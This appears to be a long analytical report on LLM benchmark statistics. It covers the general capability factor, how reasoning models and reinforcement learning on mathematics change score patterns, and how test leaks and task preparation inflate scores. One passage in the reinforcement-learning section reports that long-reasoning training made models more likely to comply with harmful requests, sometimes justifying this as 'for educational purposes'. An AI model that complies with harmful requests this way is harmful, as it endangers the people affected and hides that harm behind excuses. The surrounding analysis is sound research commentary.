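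Their published scores do allow a simple check on intercepts, because they include both the base and tuned versions of several models. The pairs below are Llama 2 at 7 and 70 billion parameters, Code Llama at 7, 13 and 34 billion, and Mistral 7B.

| Benchmark | Average change after tuning (points) | Pairs that improved |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +6.6 | 6 of 6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | +3.8 | 5 of 6 |
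| MMLU | −0.5 | 3 of 6 |
| ARC | −1.3 | 2 of 6 |
| Winogrande (common sense) | −1.3 | 3 of 6 |
| HellaSwag | −1.8 | 3 of 6 |

TruthfulQA scores rose in every pair, probably because developers try to stop models repeating misconceptions. Scores on the knowledge and common-sense tests fell slightly on average, but the changes varied widely. MMLU rose by 6 points for one Code Llama model and fell by almost 9 for Mistral. If an evaluator estimated a tuned model's factor value from MMLU, ARC, Winogrande and HellaSwag, then used an equation fitted to base models to predict its TruthfulQA score, the prediction would probably be at least 6 points too low for models like these.

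## Did reasoning models weaken the general factor?

Reasoning models improved much more at some skills than at others, but there is little evidence that they weakened the general factor. The most direct claim that they did comes from a study with only four models from the relevant period. The study's best-supported decline in the general factor happened before most reasoning models existed.

### Matched pairs of models

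OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, compares the model with GPT-4o. The last column below gives each gain in log-odds to account for the ceiling at 100 per cent.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 74.4 | 3.3 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 94.8 | 2.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5 | 92.8 | 2.2 |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2 | 64.7 | 1.0 |
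| MMMU (exam questions with images) | 69.1 | 78.2 | 0.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6 | 69.2 | 0.3 |
| MMLU | 88.0 | 90.8 | 0.3 |

In simulated programming contests, o1 reached the 89th percentile of human competitors and GPT-4o the 11th.

A rise in a single factor could explain the unequal gains only if AIME's slope were eleven times as steep as MMLU's, which is hard to believe. Physics would also need a slope six times as steep as biology's, although both are parts of the same benchmark. The biology figure is noisy because biology makes up only about a tenth of that benchmark's questions.

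o1 also beat GPT-4o on 54 of MMLU's 57 subjects, which include law and history, so its general factor value probably rose too. Writing may have been an exception. When people compared anonymous answers to open-ended requests, they preferred o1-preview, an early version of o1, to GPT-4o by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it for some natural-language tasks.

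This comparison probably makes the shift look larger than it was. OpenAI chose mostly tests that reward reasoning and generally gave o1 the maximum reasoning time. The two models may also differ in their pretraining.

Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1 avoids that last problem, because they share a base model. In log-odds, R1 scored higher than V3 by 1.8 on AIME and 1.2 on LiveCodeBench, but by only 0.5 on MMLU-Pro and 0.3 on SimpleQA. On a Chinese version of SimpleQA, R1 scored 63.7 per cent, down from V3's 68.0. A higher general factor value can't explain that drop, though R1 may just have refused more of the questions.

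R1's training data were just as uneven. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, mathematics and code made up 75 per cent of the roughly 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for supervised fine-tuning, and about 92 per cent of the tokens because their answers were much longer. Other science subjects made up about 1 per cent of the examples. R1's pattern of scores may therefore owe as much to training on mathematics and code as to a separate reasoning ability.

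### The same model with more or less reasoning

Many recent models let users choose how much the model reasons before answering. Comparing two settings of the same model holds training constant, but it measures the effect of using reasoning, not the effect of learning to reason.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on questions that most people find easy. The benchmark has 136 families, each with four variants of one question. A model's score is the estimated chance that it answers correctly all sixteen times when asked each variant four times. The table gives scores in two of the benchmark's four categories, at low effort and at the highest effort tested.

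| Model | Mathematics and symbol manipulation | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2 to 98.3 | 83.7 to 90.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1 to 97.5 | 66.8 to 69.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.9 to 85.3 | 35.9 to 55.7 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 85.5 to 93.3 | 62.1 to 47.9 |

Extra reasoning removed 94 per cent of Gemini 4 Carbon's shortfall in mathematics but only 9 per cent in vision. A ceiling can't explain the difference, because the model had plenty of room to improve in both categories. Averaged over 18 models, extra reasoning added 28.5 points on questions with awkward constraints on the answer, but 1.9 points on counting objects in a picture. About 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers came from errors of visual perception.

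The strict scoring magnifies small differences. A model with an independent 97 per cent chance of getting each answer right would score 61 on this measure, and one with a 99 per cent chance would score 85. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong, so the results don't show how often models fail at everyday tasks. But both points apply to mathematics as well as vision, so they don't explain why reasoning helps one so much more than the other.

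Reasoning can lower scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, models did better on text versions of matrix puzzles with reasoning turned off when they chose from eight answers. The researchers think that models were more likely to be misled by the wrong options when they reasoned at length. Turning reasoning off had mixed effects when the models had to write the answer themselves or when the puzzles were images.

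Gemini 4 Carbon scores much higher on math at high effort than at low effort, but nearly the same on visual perception. A score matrix that mixes effort settings could therefore produce a spurious reasoning factor, so analysts need to record the setting for every score.

Yet reasoning can affect skills very differently even when scores on those skills correlate strongly across models. When all 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam* use their highest effort, the correlations among the four categories range from 0.77 to 0.98, and the first component accounts for about 90 per cent of the variance. These figures are high partly because the sample ranges from small, fast models to the strongest available. The correlation between mathematics and vision is 0.87 across all 18 models but only 0.66 across the top 12.

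### Krakauer's four periods

David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute tracked the general factor over time in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. His score matrix covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Most scores come from developers' own reports. More than half the cells are empty, because early models predate the newer benchmarks and developers often stop reporting the older ones. Only 22 models have scores on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, and 19 of those also have a score on GPQA Diamond.

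Krakauer divided the 22 models into four periods and ran a separate principal component analysis on each.

| Period | Main development | Models | Average correlation | First component share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | Larger models, early human-feedback training | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | Very large models | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | More competing developers, mixtures of experts | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
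| September 2024 to 2025 | Reasoning before answering | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In Krakauer's account, the general factor was strongest when every developer took the same approach, training larger models on more data. It weakened as developers specialised through mixtures of experts, fine-tuning for code, tools and long reasoning.

When all 19 models with five scores were pooled, the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance. To remove the effect of general progress, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model fell above or below it. The first component's share dropped to 77 per cent, but every correlation remained positive. Progress over time therefore accounts for some of the general factor's strength, but not all of it.

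### Why four models are too few

The figure of 64 per cent for the latest period is almost uninformative because it comes from only four models. Standardised scores from four models can have at most three components, however many benchmarks there are, so the first always looks large. Random scores would give average shares of about 60 per cent for the first component and 33 per cent for the second, close to the actual 64 and 35 per cent.

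Krakauer reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 for this period and notes that it exceeds 1, a common threshold for a real factor. But on the usual scale the four eigenvalues add up to 4, and the first, with a 64 per cent share, is 2.56. That leaves only 1.44 for the other three combined. The published value seems to be too large by a factor of n ÷ (n − 1), where n is the number of models. Correcting for this gives 1.41, barely above the 1.33 that random scores give on average.

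These four models are also too few to rule out a strong general factor. If two benchmarks had a true correlation of 0.9, the correlation in a sample of four models could easily fall anywhere from −0.45 to nearly 1. Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor and calls the result descriptive.

These benchmarks would have been a problem even with a larger sample, because by September 2024, according to OpenAI, leading models did so well on MATH and GSM8K that the tests no longer separated them effectively. That weakens correlations. At least one of the four models, DeepSeek-V3, is also not a reasoning model. The low share could therefore come from chance, from tests that had become too easy, or from a real change in how abilities relate.

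### The fall before reasoning models

A comparison between the two middle periods is more reliable. On the five-benchmark set, the first component's share of variance fell from 92 per cent between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77 per cent between April and September 2024. Each figure comes from seven models, and the first component easily passed parallel analysis in both periods.

Reasoning models probably came too late to cause the fall, because OpenAI released o1-preview only on 12 September 2024. If the fall was real, earlier changes, such as heavier fine-tuning for code, probably caused it. A test for a break in the series also placed the break in early 2024. Its small p-value, 0.004, means much less than it would with independent data, because each step in the series added one model to all the previous ones.

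With only seven models per period, a difference at least this large would appear about one time in five even if the true correlations were the same in both periods. This estimate assumes that all pairs of benchmarks are equally correlated.

The later models may also have been more alike. The earlier sample ranges from Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models, to GPT-4 and stronger models. In the later period, the average score was 80 per cent instead of 59, which left less room for models to differ. If the spread of general ability had roughly halved, that alone would have lowered the general factor's share of the variance from 92 to 77 per cent, with no change in any loading. A narrower spread also caused the drop from 0.87 to 0.66 among the top models in *Humanity's First Exam*.

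General progress over time could have noticeably raised the earlier period's figure of 92 per cent, because that period lasted thirteen months and MATH scores were rising by about 34 points a year. Krakauer argues that progress can't explain the fall because models within a six-month period are nearly contemporaries, but the earlier period was more than twice that long. The detrended analysis also supports a role for progress. It includes models from both periods, yet the general factor's share is 77 per cent, no higher than in the later period alone.

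Krakauer's own parallel analysis found no second factor in any period it covered, but this is weak evidence against one. Between April and September 2024, the first of the five eigenvalues was 3.87, which left 1.13 for the other four combined. A second factor needed an eigenvalue above 1.80 to be retained, so it would have been rejected even if it had accounted for all the remaining variance.

### The rotation and the apparent trade-offs

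The first component can also change direction, meaning its weights on the benchmarks change, even if its share of the variance does not. Krakauer added models in order of release and measured the angle between each new first component and the previous one. The angle never exceeded 0.57 degrees with four benchmarks, but with five it reached 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek-V3 entered the sample. Krakauer calls this "the great rotation" and connects it with the arrival of reasoning and tool use.

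DeepSeek-V3 fits that explanation poorly, since it answers without long reasoning. Removing it from the full sample turned the component by 5.6 degrees, nearly as much as adding it did. Removing GPT-4 turned it by 3.4 degrees, and removing DeepSeek-R1, which is a reasoning model, turned it by 3.2. The sample is so small that one unusual model can move the component this far.

A turn of 6.4 degrees would also barely change how the models rank. Given the eigenvalues for the full sample, general scores computed with the old and new weights would correlate at more than 0.999.

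Krakauer also concludes that models gain some skills partly at the expense of others, but the correlations behind this conclusion give no evidence of a trade-off. Krakauer removed the first component from the benchmark scores and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Removing the first component makes most of these correlations negative automatically. When five benchmarks have equal weights, each model's leftover scores must add up to zero, so high ones must be balanced by low ones. If the leftover scores also vary equally, their average correlation is exactly −1 ÷ (5 − 1) = −0.25, almost the same as the observed average.

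The positive correlations are more interesting because they run against this built-in tendency. After the subtraction, MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. Krakauer calls these pairs "reasoning" and "execution", but they may just be the harder and easier tests. Scores on GSM8K and HumanEval rose earlier and neared the maximum while MATH and GPQA Diamond scores still had room to rise, which could produce the same pairs without separate abilities. The remaining correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond also fell from 0.92 to 0.13 between the two middle periods, though a change that large might be expected with only seven models in each.

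Krakauer also reports that the effective number of dimensions rose from 1.3 to 1.9 as reasoning models entered the five-benchmark sample. This measure equals 1 when one component holds all the variance and 5 when all five components are equal:

effective dimensions = (sum of eigenvalues)² ÷ (sum of squared eigenvalues)

The published eigenvalues for all 19 models give 1.23, so the full sample doesn't support the reported rise.

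### What larger samples add

Larger samples still have a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* used parallel analysis on the 156 models and kept only one factor. This is stronger evidence than Krakauer's failure to find a second factor, because an analysis with ten benchmarks and many more models could realistically have detected one. BenchPress, which predicts missing benchmark scores, needs only two dimensions.

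Reasoning training doesn't seem to have created the "Claudiness" component in Epoch AI's data, because both ends of the component include a mix of reasoning and non-reasoning models. One end has GPT-5 and o4-mini, which reason at length, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which don't. The other end has Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has no reasoning mode, and Claude Opus 4, which has one.

Because these samples mix models of very different strength and often of different ages, they could hide a modest weakening of the general factor among the best recent models. Reasoning training may have mainly raised intercepts for mathematics, science and code, with any extra component appearing only temporarily because some developers adopted the training before others. Alternatively, developers may now specialise enough to weaken the general factor among leading models, with reasoning as only one of several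 causes. A third possibility is that loadings changed, for example because models with more general ability gain more from the same reasoning training.

Krakauer's periods can't distinguish these possibilities. A better test would compare reasoning and non-reasoning models of similar age, with the same range of ability in each group. It would use fixed effort settings and benchmarks that neither group has nearly mastered. It would also need many more models than the 22 in Krakauer's four-benchmark analysis.

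## Does reinforcement learning on mathematics improve other skills?

In small open models, reinforcement learning on mathematics usually improves programming and science as well. It does much less for skills such as following instructions, and it sometimes lowers scores on legal, financial and medical questions. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

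Researchers can't answer either question from correlations across models, because developers may have trained the same models on every skill. Researchers can instead train copies of one base model on mathematics alone and test them on other skills.

### Two ways to train on the same problems

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, began by surveying more than 20 open reasoning models. They sorted their benchmarks into mathematics, other reasoning (such as science, code and planning) and tasks that need little reasoning (such as questions about a conversation). For each model they calculated how much of the gain in mathematics carried over:

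transferability index = average relative gain in another group ÷ average relative gain in mathematics × 100

A relative gain is the change in score divided by the starting score. A negative index means that scores in the other group fell while mathematics scores improved.

On tasks that need little reasoning, the index was negative for all nine listed models trained with supervised fine-tuning and positive for five of the six trained with reinforcement learning. The comparison is uneven because all six reinforcement-learning models started from base models, while seven of the nine fine-tuned models started from instruction-tuned models, which had more skill at everyday tasks to lose.

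Huan and colleagues avoided this problem with a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy to imitate step-by-step solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and another with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers.

| Benchmark | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
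| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
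| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning raised every score, with the largest gains on two mathematics benchmarks. In log-odds, it added 2.1 on AIME and 1.6 on MATH-500, compared with about 0.6 on GPQA Diamond, 0.5 on LiveCodeBench and almost nothing on IFEval. OlympiadBench also tests mathematics, but its score rose by only 0.3.

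A rise in the general factor alone can't easily explain these results. In Federiakin's analysis of the newer Open LLM Leaderboard, IFEval and competition mathematics had nearly the same loading on that factor, so such a rise should have increased both scores by similar amounts relative to their usual spread. The results fit the "contingent" explanation of the general factor better than the "deep" one, although the gains in science and code suggest that the abilities are not entirely separate.

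Some of the largest changes probably have little to do with ability. HaluEval tests whether a model can tell factual content from invented content, so guessing should score about 50 per cent. The fine-tuned model's score of 2.3 per cent suggests that it rarely answered in a form the scoring program could read. The base model's 10.7 per cent on ACPBench, a multiple-choice test, seems to have the same cause. Such scores strongly affect the transferability index, because a very low starting score makes the relative gain very large. Removing ACPBench lowers the reinforcement-learning model's index for other reasoning from about 80 to 15, and removing CoQA lowers its index for tasks that need little reasoning from 29 to 5.

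### Learning from the model's own answers

A later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the difference to whether the model wrote its own training answers. Training is on-policy when the model learns from answers it has just produced, and off-policy when it learns from text from another source, such as a stronger model. In further experiments, on-policy training was the key to transfer, whether the training signal came from reinforcement learning or supervised learning.

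This makes sense because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, which it was already likely to give. It makes some of them more likely and leaves most other behaviour unchanged. Imitating another model changes word choice everywhere, even on tasks unrelated to mathematics. In one of Huan's examples, a request for a resignation email, the reinforcement-learning model ranked 14 tokens differently from the base model. The fine-tuned model ranked 158 differently, many of them words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" that belong in a long solution to a problem.

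*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) also found a difference between the two methods. Its models learned to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Only the reinforcement learning improved their scores on standard mathematics benchmarks, which the training data did not include.

But off-policy training can transfer too if it lasts long enough. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned the same Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics solutions by Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, they saw weak transfer, much as Huan's team had. After eight passes, scores had risen from 37.5 to 55.1 on LiveCodeBench, from 44.1 to 63.3 on GPQA Diamond and from 64.2 to 68.9 on IFEval. Several scores fell below the base model's before recovering, so stopping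 early would have made the training look harmful.

The HaluEval score rose from 54.7 to 72.8 in Ren's experiment. A run with a single pass and smaller batches still reached 75.2. Huan's score of 2.3 for a similar model therefore probably reflects how the team tested it more than a loss of knowledge.

Ren and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on long solutions to Countdown, a number game with almost no mathematical content beyond arithmetic, and its GPQA Diamond score still rose by about 9 points. General habits, such as checking a step and backing out of a dead end, seem to be part of what carries over. Subject matter also has some effect. A copy trained on programming solutions scored 60.3 on AIME, close to the mathematics-trained copy's 66.0, but the programming-trained copy did much better on LiveCodeBench (66.9 against 55.1).

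The same habits also made models trained on long reasoning more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after justifying compliance with phrases like "for educational purposes". If an evaluator included a safety benchmark in the score matrix, this training would lower safety scores while raising mathematics and science scores.

### Breaking reasoning into smaller skills

A mathematics score combines several skills, and training could improve some while damaging others. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, built a benchmark that tests five of them separately:

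- calculation, such as finding a prime factor
- enumeration, or listing every case that meets a condition
- simulation, or following a process step by step
- fact retrieval, such as recalling the right theorem
- diagnosis, or finding the error in a flawed solution

One study tested Qwen3 models of three sizes before and after training, using questions written for each of five skills in mathematics, science, coding and everyday tasks. Models trained with reinforcement learning had fairly even profiles across the five skills. Fine-tuned models often improved sharply in one or two skills, usually calculation or diagnosis, and fell below the base model in others, such as simulation and enumeration. With both methods, mathematics training transferred only weakly to everyday tasks.

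The diagnosis scores need some caution because, to get credit, a model had to show an explicit self-check as well as answer correctly. A model that has learned to imitate solutions full of "wait" and "let's recheck" may earn that credit more easily without being better at finding errors. Bai's training set-up also follows Huan's, and Huan is a co-author of Bai's paper, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

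### Distant subjects and harder problems

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report the most pessimistic results in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive" subjects such as law, finance and medicine. Scores rose by an average of 2.9 points in the subjects each model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others.

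The second average depends heavily on four models. Three lost more than 23 points outside their training subjects and one gained 24. Without them, the average change is −0.3 points. Some of the scores are also poor measures of knowledge. Before reinforcement learning, one model scored 3.3 per cent on PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe biomedical questions on which guessing should get about a third right.

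In their own experiment, Hu's team trained separate copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from mathematics, code or knowledge-intensive subjects. The mathematics copy improved at mathematics and code but got worse at the knowledge-intensive tests. Oddly, the copy trained on knowledge-intensive questions also got worse at those tests, while improving at mathematics. With a different starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, mathematics training raised scores outside mathematics by a small but statistically significant 1.4 points, so such training doesn't always harm other skills.

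Other studies find that transfer depends on which area is trained and which is tested. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained specialists in four areas and calculated statistical bounds on their accuracy in the other three. Nine of the twelve pairings improved on the base model. Mathematics was the best area to train on and the hardest to improve by training on another, and training on database queries made the bound for mathematics 4 points worse. Mathematics training does not always help programming either. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which it raised scores on logic puzzles by about 13 per cent and lowered programming scores by 3 per cent.

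*Gym-V* (2026), which used visual tasks, suggests that one reason for such losses is that training can teach a default strategy that works in one area and fails in another. Of the training areas the paper compared, geometry transferred least.

A strategy can also fail on harder versions of the same task. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave a model a function's code and an output, and asked for inputs that would produce that output. After reinforcement learning, the model got about 90 per cent right on functions it had not seen before, usually by working backwards through the code. When the functions also changed the length of the text, accuracy fell to 6 per cent. On the three hardest variants, the model worked backwards less than half the time and otherwise tried to guess whole answers, often until it ran out of space.

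Adding problems with exactly one solution to the training data nearly doubled the use of the better strategy on the harder variants and raised accuracy on them, while scores on familiar problems stayed about the same. Two models can therefore score equally on one benchmark and differ widely on a harder one. A capability factor estimated from the familiar problems couldn't predict that difference.

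### New abilities or more reliable ones?

A model that answers more questions correctly after reinforcement learning may have learned something new, or it may now do consistently what it used to do occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart by giving the base model many attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p:

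pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem in 5 per cent of attempts has a 96 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, a measure called pass@64. Reinforcement learning might raise the success rate per attempt from 5 to 90 per cent, which would greatly raise the ordinary single-attempt score but hardly change pass@64. If the trained model solves problems that the base model never solves in a large number of attempts, it has probably gained a new ability.

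*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) made the best-known case that reinforcement learning makes models more reliable at reasoning they can already do. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used, and the range of problems the trained models could solve often narrowed as training went on. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, could add new patterns of reasoning. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (2026) explains the narrowing as a sampling effect, in which each update favours whichever answers happened to come up and the alternatives gradually disappear.

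Newer experiments had similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training, and the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The base model was already close to getting these problems right, though, succeeding on about 23 per cent of single attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on practical experience with reinforcement learning, a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19, so the team cancelled a longer training run.

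The gains also require little data. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on a tenth of the MATH training problems, which raised its score from 68.8 to 73.6. Training on all of the problems gave 74.0, as did training on the test questions themselves. Chen and colleagues see this as a weakness of the benchmarks, but one would also expect it if the training mostly brought out skills the model already had.

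The argument that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities relies mainly on longer or better-planned training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that in standard training, a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. Under DeepSeek's method, sixteen wrong answers all get the same reward, so none has an advantage over the others. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts on average, all sixteen attempts will fail 85 per cent of the time. The paper argues that a curriculum can overcome this problem.

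*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that prolonged training on varied tasks with a recipe called ProRL kept expanding the range of problems models could solve for some difficult coding tasks and some unfamiliar ones, but the range levelled off for others. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that short training mostly taught models the required answer format, while 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30 to 41 per cent even under lenient marking.

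Part of the dispute is about what counts as having an ability. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in a strict sense the base model could already produce almost any correct proof. But if it would need a billion attempts, most people would say it lacks the ability. Pass@k can also overstate the base model's ability, because a wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number. Most plausibly, short training mainly improves reliability, and long training on varied problems can also add abilities.

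### How far small experiments carry

Nearly all these experiments use open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, many from the Qwen family. The training is also short, as Huan's reinforcement learning lasted 140 steps and Hu's main runs passed through the data once. Leading laboratories train much larger models for longer and on many subjects at once, so these results can't establish an upper limit on what those laboratories' methods achieve.

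Longer training could increase or decrease transfer. In Hu's experiment, the gap between gains in mathematics and gains elsewhere widened and then levelled off. Ren's fine-tuned models, however, began to transfer only after several passes through the training data.

### What each answer predicts for the factor equation

The two answers in the dispute imply different changes in scores on a mathematics benchmark. Suppose that, given many attempts, a weaker base model can solve 40 per cent of the problems and a stronger one can solve 90 per cent. Suppose also that each model gets half of the problems it can solve right on a single attempt.

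| | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| After, if it only makes existing abilities reliable | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| After, if it teaches both models the same new skills | 50 | 75 | 25 |

If training only improves reliability, stronger models gain more, so the math benchmark's loading doubles and its intercept rises. If every model learns the same new skills, only the intercept rises. If some developers teach their models far more of these skills than others do, the new skills could appear as a separate factor. The intercepts of other benchmarks should change according to how much the training transfers, rising a little for science and code and staying the same or falling for subjects less related to mathematics.

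Ren's results allow a rough check, although they come from fine-tuning and cover only three base models. On AIME, Qwen3-14B rose from 14.7 to 66.0, Qwen3-8B from 12.0 to 47.7 and the weaker InternLM2.5-20B from 1.7 to 16.7. The stronger models gained far more percentage points, which looks like a higher loading. But the three gains are 2.4, 1.9 and 2.5 in log-odds, which looks like a shift in the intercept alone. After a change in training, a forecaster might therefore need to re-estimate both the loading and the intercept when using raw percentages, but might need only a new intercept when using a logistic scale like Epoch AI's.

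## When do targeted training and distillation separate scores from ability?

A benchmark score can overstate a model's broad ability because test questions leaked into the training data, the developer trained the model on the same kind of task (task preparation), or the model learned to imitate a stronger model's answers. The evidence is strongest for task preparation, which seems to account for a good part of what looks like a second capability factor in small open models. The evidence on imitation is more mixed. Early imitators mostly picked up the stronger model's style, but models distilled from reasoning models often also improve on subjects outside their training data.

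### Leaks, preparation and imitation

A leak of test questions into training data affects a model's results on those particular questions. Suppose a model would normally score 60 per cent on a test of 500 questions, but its training data contained 100 of them with their answers. If it memorised those answers, it would score 68 per cent. In the factor equation, the eight extra points go into the remainder for that model on that benchmark, and its other scores stay the same.

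Developers can't easily rule out leaks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) explains that a paraphrased test question gets past a filter that looks for matching text, and that a leak can also come through a training set derived from the benchmark. Careful developers therefore combine several checks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning.

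Outsiders can rarely repeat such checks. Of the 30 models covered in *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* (2025), only nine had open training data or published figures on overlap. Outsiders can still test for overlap indirectly by using release dates, because a model can't have been trained on a dataset that didn't exist when its developer collected the training data. *Task Contamination* (2023) compared models' scores on datasets released before and after 2021.

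Task preparation also raises scores on questions the model has never seen, much as coaching does for people taking IQ tests. It affects every benchmark with the same kind of task or answer format. Imitating a teacher model affects scores most where the copied answers overlap with the test, or where graders reward the teacher's style.

| Cause | Which scores are too high | Effect in the factor equation |
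|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | One benchmark, for the models that saw it | A large remainder in single cells of the score matrix |
| Task preparation | All benchmarks with that kind of task or format | A higher intercept for the prepared models |
| Imitation | Benchmarks close to the copied answers or sensitive to style | Remainders that resemble the teacher's |

If only some developers prepare their models for a task, the resulting difference in scores can look like an extra factor, as in the earlier example with four benchmarks. Imitation could have a similar effect, because if several developers' models copied the same teacher, their remainders would correlate and the models would not be fully independent.

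These patterns overlap too much for researchers to identify the cause from a score matrix alone. A model trained on leaked questions from several mathematics tests would score nearly the same as one trained on similar problems. Researchers get better evidence by training the models further themselves and checking which differences remain.

### Older and newer base models

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) did this with 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. It split them into models from before and after November 2023, about when developers' reports began to mention practices that amount to task preparation during pretraining. For example, Qwen's developers added instruction data, and Llama 3's developers chose their mixture of texts by testing alternatives on benchmarks.

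Newer models also tend to have more pretraining compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining), so the researchers adjusted for it:

accuracy = chance level + slope × max(0, log compute − threshold) + gap × newer + remainder

The variable "newer" is 1 for models from after November 2023 and 0 for the others. The threshold accounts for small models doing no better than guessing below a certain amount of compute. The gap is the newer models' average lead over older models with the same compute.

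The researchers then gave every model the same extra training. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The table shows each gap in percentage points.

| Comparison | Benchmark | Before equal training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
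| Older models with and without task training | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without task training | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |

The newer models' lead disappeared, mainly because the older models gained much more from the extra training. Some older models that had been guessing gained more than ten points. In the comparison among older models, the researchers deliberately created a similar lead by training one group on the task data, then removed it by training both groups further.

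Changing the question format gives the best evidence that newer models' lead on MMLU came from preparation rather than leaks. MMLU lists four options and asks the model to pick one. Evaluators usually run ARC and HellaSwag without listing the options, and the model's answer is the option it rates as the most likely continuation of the question. In that format, newer models had no significant lead on either test. When the researchers rewrote both tests in MMLU's format, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. When they rewrote MMLU in the format usually used for the other two tests, the lead there fell from 6.8 points to less than one.

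Memorised answers should help in either format, so leaks are an unlikely explanation. For a given amount of compute, the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, but they didn't seem to know more.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. There was no equivalent change of format, and 600,000 mathematics problems could teach a model some mathematics as well as familiarise it with the test. The older models may therefore have caught up by learning a skill that the newer ones already had, in which case the newer models' lead was real but fairly easy to reproduce.

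Newer models could still be better than older ones, because the study adjusts for compute, and more compute is one of the main reasons that models improve. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also point out that Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, which took similar compute to pretrain. The smaller model is much cheaper to run.

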